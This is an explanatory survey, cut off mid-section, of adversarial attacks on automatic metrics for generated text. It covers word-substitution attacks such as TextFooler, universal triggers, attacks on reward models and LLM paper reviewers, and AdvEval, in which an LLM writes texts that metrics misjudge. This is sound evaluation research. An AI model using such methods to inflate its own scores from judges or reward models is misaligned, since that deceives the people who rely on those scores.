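# Adversarial attacks on automatic metrics for generated text, and how they differ from attacks on classifiers

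## How generated text is scored and how text classifiers are attacked

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of generated text, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. The score stands in for human judgement, which is slow and expensive. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) estimates that a simple manual evaluation at one annual summarization contest requires more than 3,000 hours of human effort. Developers therefore rely on metrics to compare systems, check whether a change helped, and sometimes train the systems.

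An adversarial attack on a metric is a search for texts that the metric scores far higher or lower than people would. The method comes from research on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. That research began with images, where small changes to a picture could change the category the classifier assigned. An input built to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example.

To tell whether an attack has produced a wrong output, researchers need to know the right one. If the target is a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, they can usually use the correct label of the original review. Attacks on a metric require them to establish how good the text used in the attack is, which they have done in quite different ways.

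### The families of metric

In what follows, the candidate is the generated text under evaluation, and a reference is a human-written text with which a metric compares it.

The oldest metrics still in wide use count shared words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), built theirs for translation at IBM. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and computes precision: the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It does this for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four precisions p₁ to p₄, and multiplies by a penalty for short output:

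BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the candidate text is longer than the reference text, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and candidate. This design already includes two defences against nonsense. A candidate that repeats "the" seven times would have perfect single-word precision against "The cat is on the mat", so BLEU credits a word only as often as it occurs in a reference, which lowers the precision to 2/7. The length penalty lowers the scores of short candidates such as "of the", whose words may all match a reference.

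ROUGE, Lin's metric for summaries, began from recall: the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate recovers. Later work often reports a version that balances recall and precision, which Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, write as follows:

ROUGE-N = 2 × (shared n-grams) / (n-grams in candidate + n-grams in reference)

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of shared n-grams. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score's denominator is the total number of words in the two texts.

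Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix weaknesses in BLEU. It pairs individual words that are identical, share a stem, or are listed as synonyms in a dictionary. It then combines precision P and recall R as 10PR / (R + 9P), which gives most of the weight to recall, and subtracts up to half of the result when the matched words are in a different order.

A short example shows what these counts miss. Take the reference "the dog bit the man" and the candidate "the man bit the dog". All five words match, so ROUGE-1 is 5/5, or 1.0. Of the four two-word sequences in the reference, the candidate contains three ("the dog", "bit the" and "the man"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The longest common subsequence is "the bit the", three words out of five, so ROUGE-L is 0.6. Because the two sentences are equally long, recall, precision and the balanced score all coincide. Now compare a candidate that keeps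 the meaning:

| Candidate | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | reversed | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| the man was bitten by the dog | kept | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The wrong sentence scores higher on all three measures. The first row shows overrating, where a text that people would rate low gets a high score, and the second leans towards underrating, the opposite error. METEOR's penalty for word order helps only a little, since the reversed sentence matches in four separate chunks and still scores 0.74. BLEU gives both candidates zero because neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

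Embedding metrics measure degrees of similarity instead of counting exact matches. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows why this helps, using the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although the latter is closer in meaning to the reference. BERTScore runs the candidate and reference through BERT, a language model that turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector reflecting its context. For each piece of the reference, the metric finds the most similar piece of the candidate, by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages these best matches to get recall. The same procedure in the other direction gives precision, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. Raw scores fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues offer an optional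 rescaling that sets zero at the average score of a million random sentence pairs.

A third family of metrics learns the whole scoring rule from human ratings, whereas BERTScore's matching rule is set by hand. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) adds one linear layer on top of BERT and trains both to predict human ratings of a candidate by minimizing the squared error. Because ratings are scarce, often a few thousand examples, Sellam and colleagues first trained the model on about 6.5 million artificial pairs, made from Wikipedia sentences by filling in blanked-out words, translating into another language and back, and dropping words. The target values for these pairs came partly from BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, so BLEURT starts out imitating older metrics. COMET and MetricX, two translation metrics discussed in later sections, also learn from human ratings. COMET takes the source sentence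 as input, along with the candidate and the reference.

Reference-free metrics score a candidate text using only the source text or prompt, so they can be used where nobody has written a model answer. In translation, this task is also called quality estimation. CometKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET from 2022, has 550 million parameters, which is small by current standards. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) tested it on difficult pairs of translations, where it had to pick the one that people had rated higher. From English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86 percent of the time, against 80 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it was correct only 59 percent of the time, against 77 percent for GPT-4o.

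Language-model judges need no special training. A developer prompts a large language model to score a candidate or pick the better of two. The wording of the prompt sets the criterion, so the same model can judge both dialogue and summaries. Scores can vary from one run to the next. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted their judge eight times for a rating on a 100-point scale and took the mean.

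### How researchers validate a metric

Researchers trust a metric when its scores agree with human ratings. To test this, they collect outputs from real systems, have people rate them, and compute the correlation between the ratings and the metric's scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. At the system level, they average the scores for each translation or summarization system and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the segment level, they compare scores and ratings for individual texts.

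The same metric can agree with human ratings to very different degrees at the two levels. On one set of Chinese-to-English translations, Banerjee and Lavie found a correlation of 0.964 between METEOR and human ratings for whole systems, but an average of only 0.331 for single sentences. Averaging explains much of the gap, because errors on individual sentences cancel out over a large test set. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU depends on this. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference uses "economy of East Asia", but over hundreds of sentences such losses should affect all systems about equally.

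That reasoning holds when every system is a real attempt at translation, and the evidence for the early metrics is weaker than their highest reported correlations suggest. BLEU's correlations of 0.99 with monolingual judges and 0.96 with bilingual judges were based on just three machine systems and two human translators, who scored far above the machines. Lin compared ROUGE with ratings of coverage, or how much of a human summary's content the candidate contained, and not with ratings of how well it read. The correlations reached 0.99 on single news articles from 2002, but ROUGE-L's were between 0.49 and 0.65 for 100-word summaries of several documents.

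Learned metrics have improved most at scoring single texts. Sellam and colleagues used data from WMT, a yearly translation contest that also ranks metrics. On the 2017 translations into English, sentence-level correlation with human ratings averaged 0.475 for BLEU, 0.768 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.818 for BLEURT.

Language-model judges have a more mixed record. Gehrmann asked several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the source article supported a given summary. The best of them reached a correlation of 0.50 with human answers, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained on ratings for this task. The two reasoning models agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, while the human raters agreed 73 percent of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models respond to the same features of the text. If so, asking a second model is a weaker check than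 it appears.

All of these figures come from texts that ordinary systems produced. A metric can show a high correlation on such texts and still give absurd scores to texts that no translation system would produce, and an attacker is free to submit those.

### Attacks on text classifiers

Most of the techniques for attacking language models with altered text were first developed against classifiers. A standard example is TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tried on programs that label film reviews, among other tasks. It works in the black-box setting: the attacker can submit texts and see the predicted label and the model's confidence, but nothing of the model's internals. (With white-box access, the attacker can also inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output.)

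Suppose the classifier has correctly labelled a review as negative. TextFooler first measures how much that label depends on each word. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened review, and scores the word's importance by how far the confidence in "negative" falls. If the deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in "positive" to the word's score. It then sorts the words by score and removes function words such as "the" from the list, because replacing them would break the grammar.

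It then works down the list, starting with the most important word. It finds up to 50 near neighbours of that word in an existing set of word vectors tuned for finding synonyms, and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It puts each one into the review and uses a separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to measure how similar the new review is to the old one. It discards replacements that fall below a similarity threshold. If any of the remaining replacements flip the label, the attack picks whichever of those leaves the review most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

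One test review said that the characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive, though a person would still call the review negative.

The attack was very effective against the models of its day. On short film reviews, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent by changing about a sixth of the words, using 166 queries per review. On longer IMDB film reviews, the accuracy of an older type of network fell from 89.8 to 0.3 percent with 5.1 percent of the words changed. The ranking step matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews was still 68.3 percent.

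These figures measure errors only if the true labels have stayed the same. The assumption that a small change to an input leaves its correct answer unchanged is called label preservation. TextFooler relies on this assumption and reuses the original text's label without checking it. Jin and colleagues afterwards had human judges label 100 altered film reviews, and the judges' labels agreed with those for the originals 92 percent of the time. Agreement was 85 percent when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" may be harmless in a review, but the new sentence no longer follows from a premise about a kid.

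Other researchers doubted that the replacements were synonyms. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the altered texts often had a different meaning and that 38 percent introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the similarity thresholds until human judges were satisfied, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion of success, fell by more than 70 percentage points. In a crowdsourced evaluation in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people also tended to deny that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw it in context. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, attributed part of the problem to methods that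 look up synonyms without considering which sense of a word the sentence uses.

This criticism weakens the claim that the changes are imperceptible more than the claim that the classifier was wrong. A film review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognizably negative, and with only two possible labels, that is enough to keep the original label correct.

TextFooler attacks each review separately, while a universal attack uses one string that works on nearly every input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find such strings. The search begins with a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of reviews. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement for each word would push the whole batch furthest towards the wrong label, makes the swap, and repeats with further batches. Adding one resulting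 string, "zoning tapping fiennes", to the start of positive reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. The search excluded words that express sentiment, because putting "amazing" before a negative review would prove little.

The search needs white-box access, but its results can be used without it. Attacks often transfer, meaning a text found by attacking one model also fools another. Wallace and colleagues used two models to find triggers for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on a third. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9 to 0.5 percent on pairs where the correct answer was "yes, it follows". However, adding "nobody" may change the sentence's meaning, which is less likely with a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". TextFooler's examples transferred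 less well. BERT was still 87.9 percent accurate on IMDB reviews altered to fool the older network.

Work of this kind continued into 2026. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still measures each word's importance by deleting words one at a time, and *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) applies word-level attacks to Arabic. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) looks for triggers that read naturally, because simple filters can catch strings like "zoning tapping fiennes". For defense, *RTD-Guard* (2026) is a method for detecting replaced words, and *S-GBT* (2026) aims for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no substitution within a given set can change the label.

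Researchers have also turned from classifiers to models that output a score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study search engines' ranking models together with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Most of their attacks start with a text already known to be the worse of two, such as an answer that people rejected, and edit it until it outscores the better one. Because the two texts were compared before the editing, Tamber and colleagues have to assume that the edits did not make a bad answer good. This assumption extends label preservation from classifiers to scores.

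### The two goals stated formally

Write F(x) for the label that a classifier gives to a text x, and y(x) for the label that people would give. The attacker starts from a text that the classifier gets right, so that F(x) = y(x), and looks for a second text x′ such that

Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, y(x′) = y(x), and F(x′) ≠ y(x).

Sim is a measure of similarity and ε is the lowest value allowed. Jin and colleagues' definition contains only the first and last conditions. The similarity requirement is meant to ensure the middle one, that the true label is unchanged, and it lets the attacker make thousands of attempts without asking anyone to check the label.

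For a metric, write M(c, t, r) for the score that a candidate t receives, given a source or prompt c and, if the metric uses one, a reference r. Write H(c, t) for the score that people would give, on the same scale. An attacker who wants overrating looks for a text t with

M(c, t, r) − H(c, t) > τ,

where τ is the size of disagreement that counts as a success. For underrating, the two terms change places. Chen and colleagues state the goal in this two-sided way, as a search for responses on which the metric and human judgement disagree in either direction.

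Success can also be defined for whole systems. Mu and Lim, whose programs write non-summaries that beat good summarizers on ROUGE, count an attack as successful if a far worse system scores higher than a better one. This definition only requires knowing that one system's output is plainly worse, not an absolute value for H.

Neither version includes an original text x or a limit on how much the attacker may change it. The candidate can be an edited translation, a newly written text or a string of symbols. An attacker who starts from an existing text can try to reuse its human rating for the altered text, as TextFooler does with labels. The first attacks on translation metrics took this approach.

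## Word-substitution attacks from classification tried on translation metrics

If attacks on classifiers also worked on metrics, developers could find a metric's weak spots automatically instead of writing test cases by hand. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, using German-to-English translations from the 2019 WMT contest. Their attacks included TextFooler, which replaces important words with near neighbours, and BERT-Attack, which also starts with the most important words but takes its replacements from BERT's predictions of what fits the sentence. They also ran TextFooler-Adjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues with higher similarity thresholds and a grammar checker.

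These attacks are designed to change a classifier's label, but a metric outputs a number. Leiter and colleagues therefore split each metric's scores into top, middle and bottom thirds, and attacked the 440 translations that every metric in the study had placed in its top third. An attack succeeded if it moved a translation into the bottom third. They tried to lower scores rather than raise them because making a translation worse is much easier than improving it.

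By this count, BERT-Attack and TextFooler did very well against metrics trained on human ratings, less well against embedding metrics, and worst against word-overlap metrics. That order is odd, because a synonym missing from the reference should lower a word-overlap score. TextFooler-Adjusted rarely succeeded. Its highest success rate was 22 percent, against TransQuest, a reference-free metric trained on human ratings.

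Three of the co-authors then compared the altered translations from 240 of the successful attacks with the originals for adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys. They rated each altered translation as equally adequate, worse, or much worse, and only about 9 percent were equally adequate. Changing "a huge step" to "a massive step" was harmless, but other changes turned "In Spain" into "Across Castellano" and "too early for that" into "too after for that". A metric that gives a much lower score to a translation damaged in this way is working correctly. The attacks on MoverScore, an embedding metric, reduced adequacy the most, so many of the lower scores it gave were probably correct.

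The 9 percent figure is rough. The judges worked without guidelines, and their sample came from the best and worst tenths of the attacks, ranked by sentence similarity and grammar, rather than from a random draw. They agreed fairly well on whether a translation's adequacy had changed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on how far adequacy had fallen. Still, 115 of the 240 sampled attacks came from the best tenth, so the sampling is unlikely to explain the low share.

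### What label preservation requires of a translation

Leiter and colleagues explain the failure with an example. Changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich" does not affect the sentiment, so a sentiment classifier should give the same label. But if the source sentence is about Bill, the new translation is wrong. A translation's correct score stays the same only if its whole meaning does, and word-substitution attacks seldom preserve the whole meaning.

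Chen and colleagues make the same argument about dialogue. Suppose two people are discussing a film and one replies, "That's my favorite movie." If an attack changes "movie" to "dish", the reply is as positive as before but no longer relevant, so a metric that measures relevance should score it lower.

Human checks of TextFooler's output fit this explanation. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel its altered texts, they agreed with the original label 92 percent of the time for film reviews and 85 percent of the time for entailment, where more of the meaning matters. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that on a still more demanding task, deciding whether two questions have the same meaning, people labelled only 71.5 percent of TextFooler's examples correctly, partly because of replacements such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". These results are not strictly comparable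 with the 9 percent for translations, since any loss of adequacy counted as a change there. When Morris and colleagues asked people directly whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, the average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4.

The problem affects attacks that seek underrating more than those that seek overrating. Chen and colleagues note that substituting words makes it easy to produce bad texts that a metric still rates highly, but hard to produce good texts that it rates low. Leiter and colleagues were looking for underrating. If a metric ignored the change from Bill to Tom, an attack seeking overrating would have succeeded, and recent metrics do sometimes mishandle names. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) swapped names in the reference and left the translation unchanged. Two large learned metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL,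 scored the translation higher against the falsified reference than against the original in 27 and 23 percent of cases, respectively.

### The similarity check is also a model

Attacks such as TextFooler use a similarity model to reject edits that change the meaning. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this is circular when the target is a translation metric, because the metric is itself roughly a model of similarity in meaning. If the similarity model rates the altered translation as equivalent to the original but the metric's score drops sharply, the metric may have penalized a harmless edit too heavily, or the similarity model may have missed a change in meaning. A similarity model reliable enough to show which of these happened would arguably be a better metric than the one under attack.

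*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) had already raised this problem for classifiers. In one example, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side, and the attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly switches from "follows" to "contradicts". But the Universal Sentence Encoder, the similarity model used in TextFooler, gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would count the switch as a classifier error. Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model a second-order adversarial example.

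To measure how common these are, Morris attacked the similarity models directly. The attack replaces at least three words with their antonyms from a dictionary, so that the meaning almost certainly changes, and succeeds if the similarity score stays above the threshold. A language model filters out antonyms that do not fit the context. Morris also ran an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers, filtered by the same similarity model, and repeated both attacks at many thresholds. As the threshold falls, a good similarity model accepts many synonym attacks before it accepts many antonym attacks. Morris summarized this as an area under a curve, where 0 means a useless filter and higher is better.

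The test compared two similarity models, the metric BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder. BERTScore did worse on all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, with gaps ranging from a near tie to 0.575 against 0.721. It had done better than the encoder on a fixed set of sentences altered with synonyms and antonyms, but that result did not predict how well it would withstand a search for its errors. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at judging changes of one or two words, whereas the attack required three or more.

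Morris found that synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks on the similarity models, and inferred that most published adversarial examples may be real classifier errors. This evidence is indirect because it compares the success rates of two different attacks without establishing which model was wrong in each case. The inference also applies poorly to translation, where Leiter and colleagues found that most of the altered texts really were worse.

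### Searching without a similarity check

Huang and Baldwin responded to the circularity by dropping the similarity check. They accepted that an edit might damage a translation, and asked whether the metric's score fell further than people's ratings did. They call such an excessive drop over-penalization, which is a form of underrating.

Huang and Baldwin attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET using 19,000 German-to-English translations by systems in the 2012, 2017 and 2022 WMT contests, each with a reference of more than ten words. They rescaled each metric so that its scores on these translations had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An altered translation qualified if it lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation. The only other restriction was on fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, could rise by no more than 10.

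They ran four black-box search methods:

- CLARE blanks out parts of a sentence and uses a language model to fill them, which lets it replace, insert or merge words.
- A genetic algorithm substitutes words that are close in a set of vectors tuned for synonyms, and keeps improving a population of altered sentences.
- Input Reduction repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the metric's output.
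- DeepWordBug adds, deletes, swaps or replaces characters.

The searches produced 102,176 qualifying translations in total. Success varied greatly by method and metric. The shares below combine all three years.

| Search method | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 99% | 99% | 21% |
| Genetic algorithm | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| Input Reduction | 41% | 32% | 51% |
| DeepWordBug | 9% | 9% | 13% |

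These rates do not yet measure how often the metrics err, because the attacks had no limit on changes in meaning. CLARE's near-perfect rate mainly shows that an attack can nearly always damage a translation enough to lower its score. The pattern is different for COMET, where deletions work better than substitutions.

To measure how much the edits had damaged the translations, Huang and Baldwin paid ten fluent English speakers to rate how well each translation expressed the meaning of the reference. The raters saw the original and altered versions side by side in random order, with the changed words highlighted. Huang and Baldwin expected this layout to make people exaggerate the difference, which would make it harder to show that metrics over-penalized the edits. They discarded about a third of the batches because the raters failed built-in checks, such as rating repeated items consistently.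 This left ratings from at least three people for each of 2,800 pairs.

In one example, the search changed "pot" to "casserole" in the translation "Note: I don't have an oven, just a large pot." COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations, and the human rating by 0.95. The metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating in 25 of the 36 combinations of three metrics, three years and four search methods. The metrics' correlations with human ratings also worsened in most cases. The results were worst for 2022, when the original translations were better. On those translations, CLARE and the genetic algorithm each reduced COMET's correlation by more than 0.4 and BLEURT's by more than 0.2. Huang and Baldwin think this is probably because both metrics were trained on earlier years' data and generalize poorly to good translations with small changes.

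### Whether the search creates the gap

Huang and Baldwin conclude that metrics tend to over-penalize damaged translations. However, they kept only edits that sharply lowered the metric's score, which selects for random error in the metric as well as real damage. Human ratings of the same texts do not repeat that error, so they will fall less on average, even if the metric is generally no harsher than people.

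A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the real damage from an edit follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the metric measures it with an unbiased random error of the same spread. Among edits that lower the metric's score by more than 1, the average drop in score would be about 1.42, but the average real damage would be only about 0.96. This example assumes that edits are picked at random. An attack tries many versions and follows the ones that lower the score most, which should make the gap larger.

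The units also differ, because the standard deviation for each metric comes from the 19,000 original translations, while the one for human ratings comes from each rater's own scores, including those for damaged translations. Including damaged translations tends to widen the spread of ratings, so the same loss of quality amounts to fewer standard deviations. The side-by-side layout has the opposite effect, but it is hard to know how large that effect is.

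The study shows that searches can find particular translations that these metrics underrate, and the "casserole" sentence is a convincing case. The comparison between years is also stronger than the overall claim, since the searches succeeded about equally often in all three years. But the 25 significant results do not show that metrics generally penalize small edits too heavily, because testing that requires edits chosen without regard to their effect on the score.

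Studies with such edits give mixed results. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) finds that synonyms and paraphrases in Indian languages barely lower COMET's scores. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) compared 1,031 edits that introduced an error with 334 acceptable variations, such as dividing the sentences differently. They report that nearly all the metrics, including COMET, the newer MetricX-24 and a prompted GPT model, tolerated the acceptable variations. However, they standardized the score changes within each metric, which normally sets the average change to zero, so this result may mean only that acceptable variations lowered scores less than the average edit did. They also found that no metric reliably penalized a wrong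 tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke".

*AskQE* (2025) provides evidence that metrics do penalize synonyms too heavily. It reports scores from two reference-free metrics for edits of known severity. On English-to-Spanish translations, xCOMET-QE averaged 0.882 after a synonym replacement, a minor change, and 0.885 after an addition that seriously altered the meaning. Spelling mistakes scored higher than either, at 0.926. MetricX-QE, where a lower score is better, rated synonyms worse (3.3) than the serious additions (2.5). Both metrics penalized edits that replaced part of the meaning much more heavily. Some of the synonyms may also have fitted their sentences badly, as Chiang found with attacks on classifiers. These metrics seem to penalize some harmless substitutions too much and to miss some serious errors, with no clear general bias towards harshness.

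### Comparing BERTScore with itself

Huang and Baldwin also tried a test that needs neither human ratings nor a second model. BERTScore can compare any two sentences, so it can serve as both the metric and the similarity check. Write o for the original translation, p for the altered one, r for the reference, and B for the rescaled BERTScore. The search looks for an altered translation such that

B(o, o) − B(p, o) < 0.3 and B(o, r) − B(p, r) > 0.4.

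The first condition means that BERTScore rates the altered translation as close to the original. The second means that it rates the altered translation as notably worse than the original against the reference. Ordinary distances cannot meet both conditions, because moving a point by less than 0.3 cannot change its distance from any other point by more than 0.3.

In one successful case, the search changed "a lot of Latin American ingredients" to "a lot of good Latin American ingredients". The altered sentence scored 0.27 lower against the original and 0.40 lower against the reference. Such cases were rare. In a sample of 4,000 translations, CLARE found them for 2.6 to 5.8 percent, depending on the year. The genetic algorithm found them for at most 1.6 percent, Input Reduction for at most 1.3 percent, and DeepWordBug for none. A similar test on BLEURT found none in 1,000 translations, although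 it required a workaround because BLEURT treats the candidate and the reference differently.

This test doesn't require knowing the true quality, but it shows less. The two thresholds are close together, so a contradiction can be small, as it is in the example. Similarity scores based on cosines also need not behave like distances, so a contradiction does not identify which of the two comparisons is wrong. Low contradiction rates are only mildly reassuring, because the test cannot detect consistent mistakes, such as BERTScore overlooking an antonym in both comparisons.

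### Later attacks on language-model judges

More recent studies have tried the same attacks on models that grade answers and research papers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports attacks on an evaluator of long answers built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. TextFooler changed the evaluator's prediction on 15.6 percent of test cases and DeepWordBug on 25 percent. GPT-4o's performance as a judge fell by about 3 percent on the texts TextFooler altered. These results depend on the edits not affecting quality, which is doubtful for DeepWordBug because it introduces typing errors that can make an answer worse.

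Label preservation is more plausible when the text is very long, because changing a few words should hardly affect the quality of a whole paper. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, edited short passages in research papers and asked four language models to score each paper on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. They counted an attack as successful if the total of the eight scores rose by at least one point, and TextFooler succeeded 85 to 92 percent of the time. The average rise was between 3.0 and 4.7 points, depending on the model.

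Selection may bias the result in the opposite direction here, making the attack look more effective than it is. The attack queried the model about 50 times per paper and kept the version with the highest total score. Language model scores can vary between runs, so the best of 50 attempts may beat a single score for the original paper even if the edits have no effect. Comparing that best score with the best of 50 scores for the original paper would show how much of the increase comes from the edits.

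Tamber and colleagues need no similarity model because they edit answers that people had already rejected. They allow up to 512 editing steps, far more than an attack that has to preserve meaning could use. They assume that the edited answers are still bad, and even after hundreds of word swaps they probably are. TextFooler's assumption that the edited text keeps its meaning is riskier, because a single swap can make a correct translation wrong.

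## AdvEval: a language model writes texts on which people and metrics disagree

Chen and colleagues dropped the requirement that an attack make only small changes to an existing text. In their attack, AdvEval, a large language model writes new texts, and a language-model judge estimates the quality of each one. This estimate replaces human judgement both during the search and when counting successes.

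### How the search works

Each run attacks one metric on one input, such as a dialogue that needs a reply or an article that needs a summary. It looks either for good text that the metric underrates or for bad text that it overrates. The steps are as follows:

1. A language model, the generator, receives a prompt that describes the task and asks for a response with a higher score. When the aim is good text, the prompt can also list the criteria for a good response.
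2. The metric under attack scores each candidate. The judge, which Chen and colleagues call the gold evaluator, also rates it, averaging eight attempts.
3. The program combines the two scores into one feedback score and adds the candidate and its score to the generator's prompt. The prompt keeps only the ten best candidates so far, in ascending order.
4. The loop repeats until the feedback score reaches a threshold or the number of rounds reaches a limit. The program then returns the candidate with the highest feedback score.

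The feedback score measures how far the judge and the metric disagree in the desired direction:

Underrating: S_feedback = α × S_gold − S_metric

Overrating: S_feedback = S_metric − α × S_gold

Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger α gives the judge more influence over the search, but Chen and colleagues set it to 1 throughout and did not tune it. The generator gets no explanation of the scores, so it has to infer from the ten examples what makes the gap larger.

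An attack succeeds if the result passes two thresholds:

Underrating: S_gold > 70 and S_gold − S_metric > 40

Overrating: S_gold < 30 and S_metric − S_gold > 40

The first condition requires the judge to rate the text as clearly good or clearly bad, and the second requires the metric's score to differ widely from the judge's. AdvEval therefore cannot find a metric's errors on texts of middling quality.

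In one test dialogue about a steamed fish, the last speaker asks, "Is it good?" The original reply calls it "a most popular dish". To find a good reply that the metric would underrate, TextFooler changed "dish" to "flat", which makes no sense. For the same purpose, AdvEval wrote "You'll never eat better." AdvEval's bad reply was "I have never had it", which is odd from someone who has just recommended the fish, though some readers might accept it.

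### Success rates

Chen and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets, with 100 samples from each. The datasets covered dialogue replies, summaries, and questions written to fit a given article and answer. The metrics ranged from BLEU and ROUGE to prompted language models. For dialogue, PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, was both generator and judge. PaLM 2 invented too many facts to write good summaries and questions, so a November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote and judged those. PaLM 2 still handled the bad summaries and questions. Both models are now several generations old.

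The comparison included TextFooler and BERT-Attack, each with the same budget of 300 queries as AdvEval, and hand-written rules, each designed for one direction. These are the average success rates on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations:

| Attack | Good replies underrated | Bad replies overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: replace with synonyms | 4% | – |
| Rule: extend phrases | 6% | – |
| Rule: jumble the text | – | 31% |
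| Rule: negate the previous utterance | – | 44% |
| TextFooler | 34% | 47% |
| BERT-Attack | 42% | 57% |
| AdvEval | 92% | 94% |

The underrating averages cover ten metrics, and the overrating averages cover the seven that do not use a reference. AdvEval had the highest success rate on every metric in both directions, except that TextFooler got Baichuan-13B, a prompted language model, to overrate 98 percent of bad replies, compared with 97 percent for AdvEval.

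Results on the other tasks were more mixed. For questions, AdvEval averaged 61 percent for underrating and 93 percent for overrating. Good questions are harder to vary because they must be answerable from the article and match the given answer. For summaries, the rates were 85 and 59 percent. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore raised the underrating average considerably, because they underrated good summaries in 97 to 100 percent of cases. The three reference-free metrics averaged only 70 percent. Against one of them, UniEval, TextFooler did better than AdvEval on dialogue summaries, with 48 percent compared to 33 percent.

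Success against BLEU is unsurprising, since a good reply may share no words with the reference. The fixed thresholds can also make a difference in scale look like a successful attack. If a metric ranked every text perfectly but never gave a score above 30, every text that the judge rated above 70 would count as a success. A low scale can't explain the results for reference-free dialogue metrics, because those metrics also gave high scores to bad replies. But for metrics that use a reference, Chen and colleagues tested only whether good texts got low scores, so a low scale could still explain those results.

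### Errors made by the judge

The feedback formula depends on the judge being right. With α at 1, and H again standing for the score that people would give, the feedback for underrating is

S_gold − S_metric = (H − S_metric) + (S_gold − H).

The first bracket is the metric's error, and the second is the judge's. The search cannot separate the two errors, so a mediocre text that the judge overrates by 40 points scores as high as a good text that the metric underrates by 40 points. Averaging eight ratings reduces random variation in the judge's scores, but not errors it makes every time.

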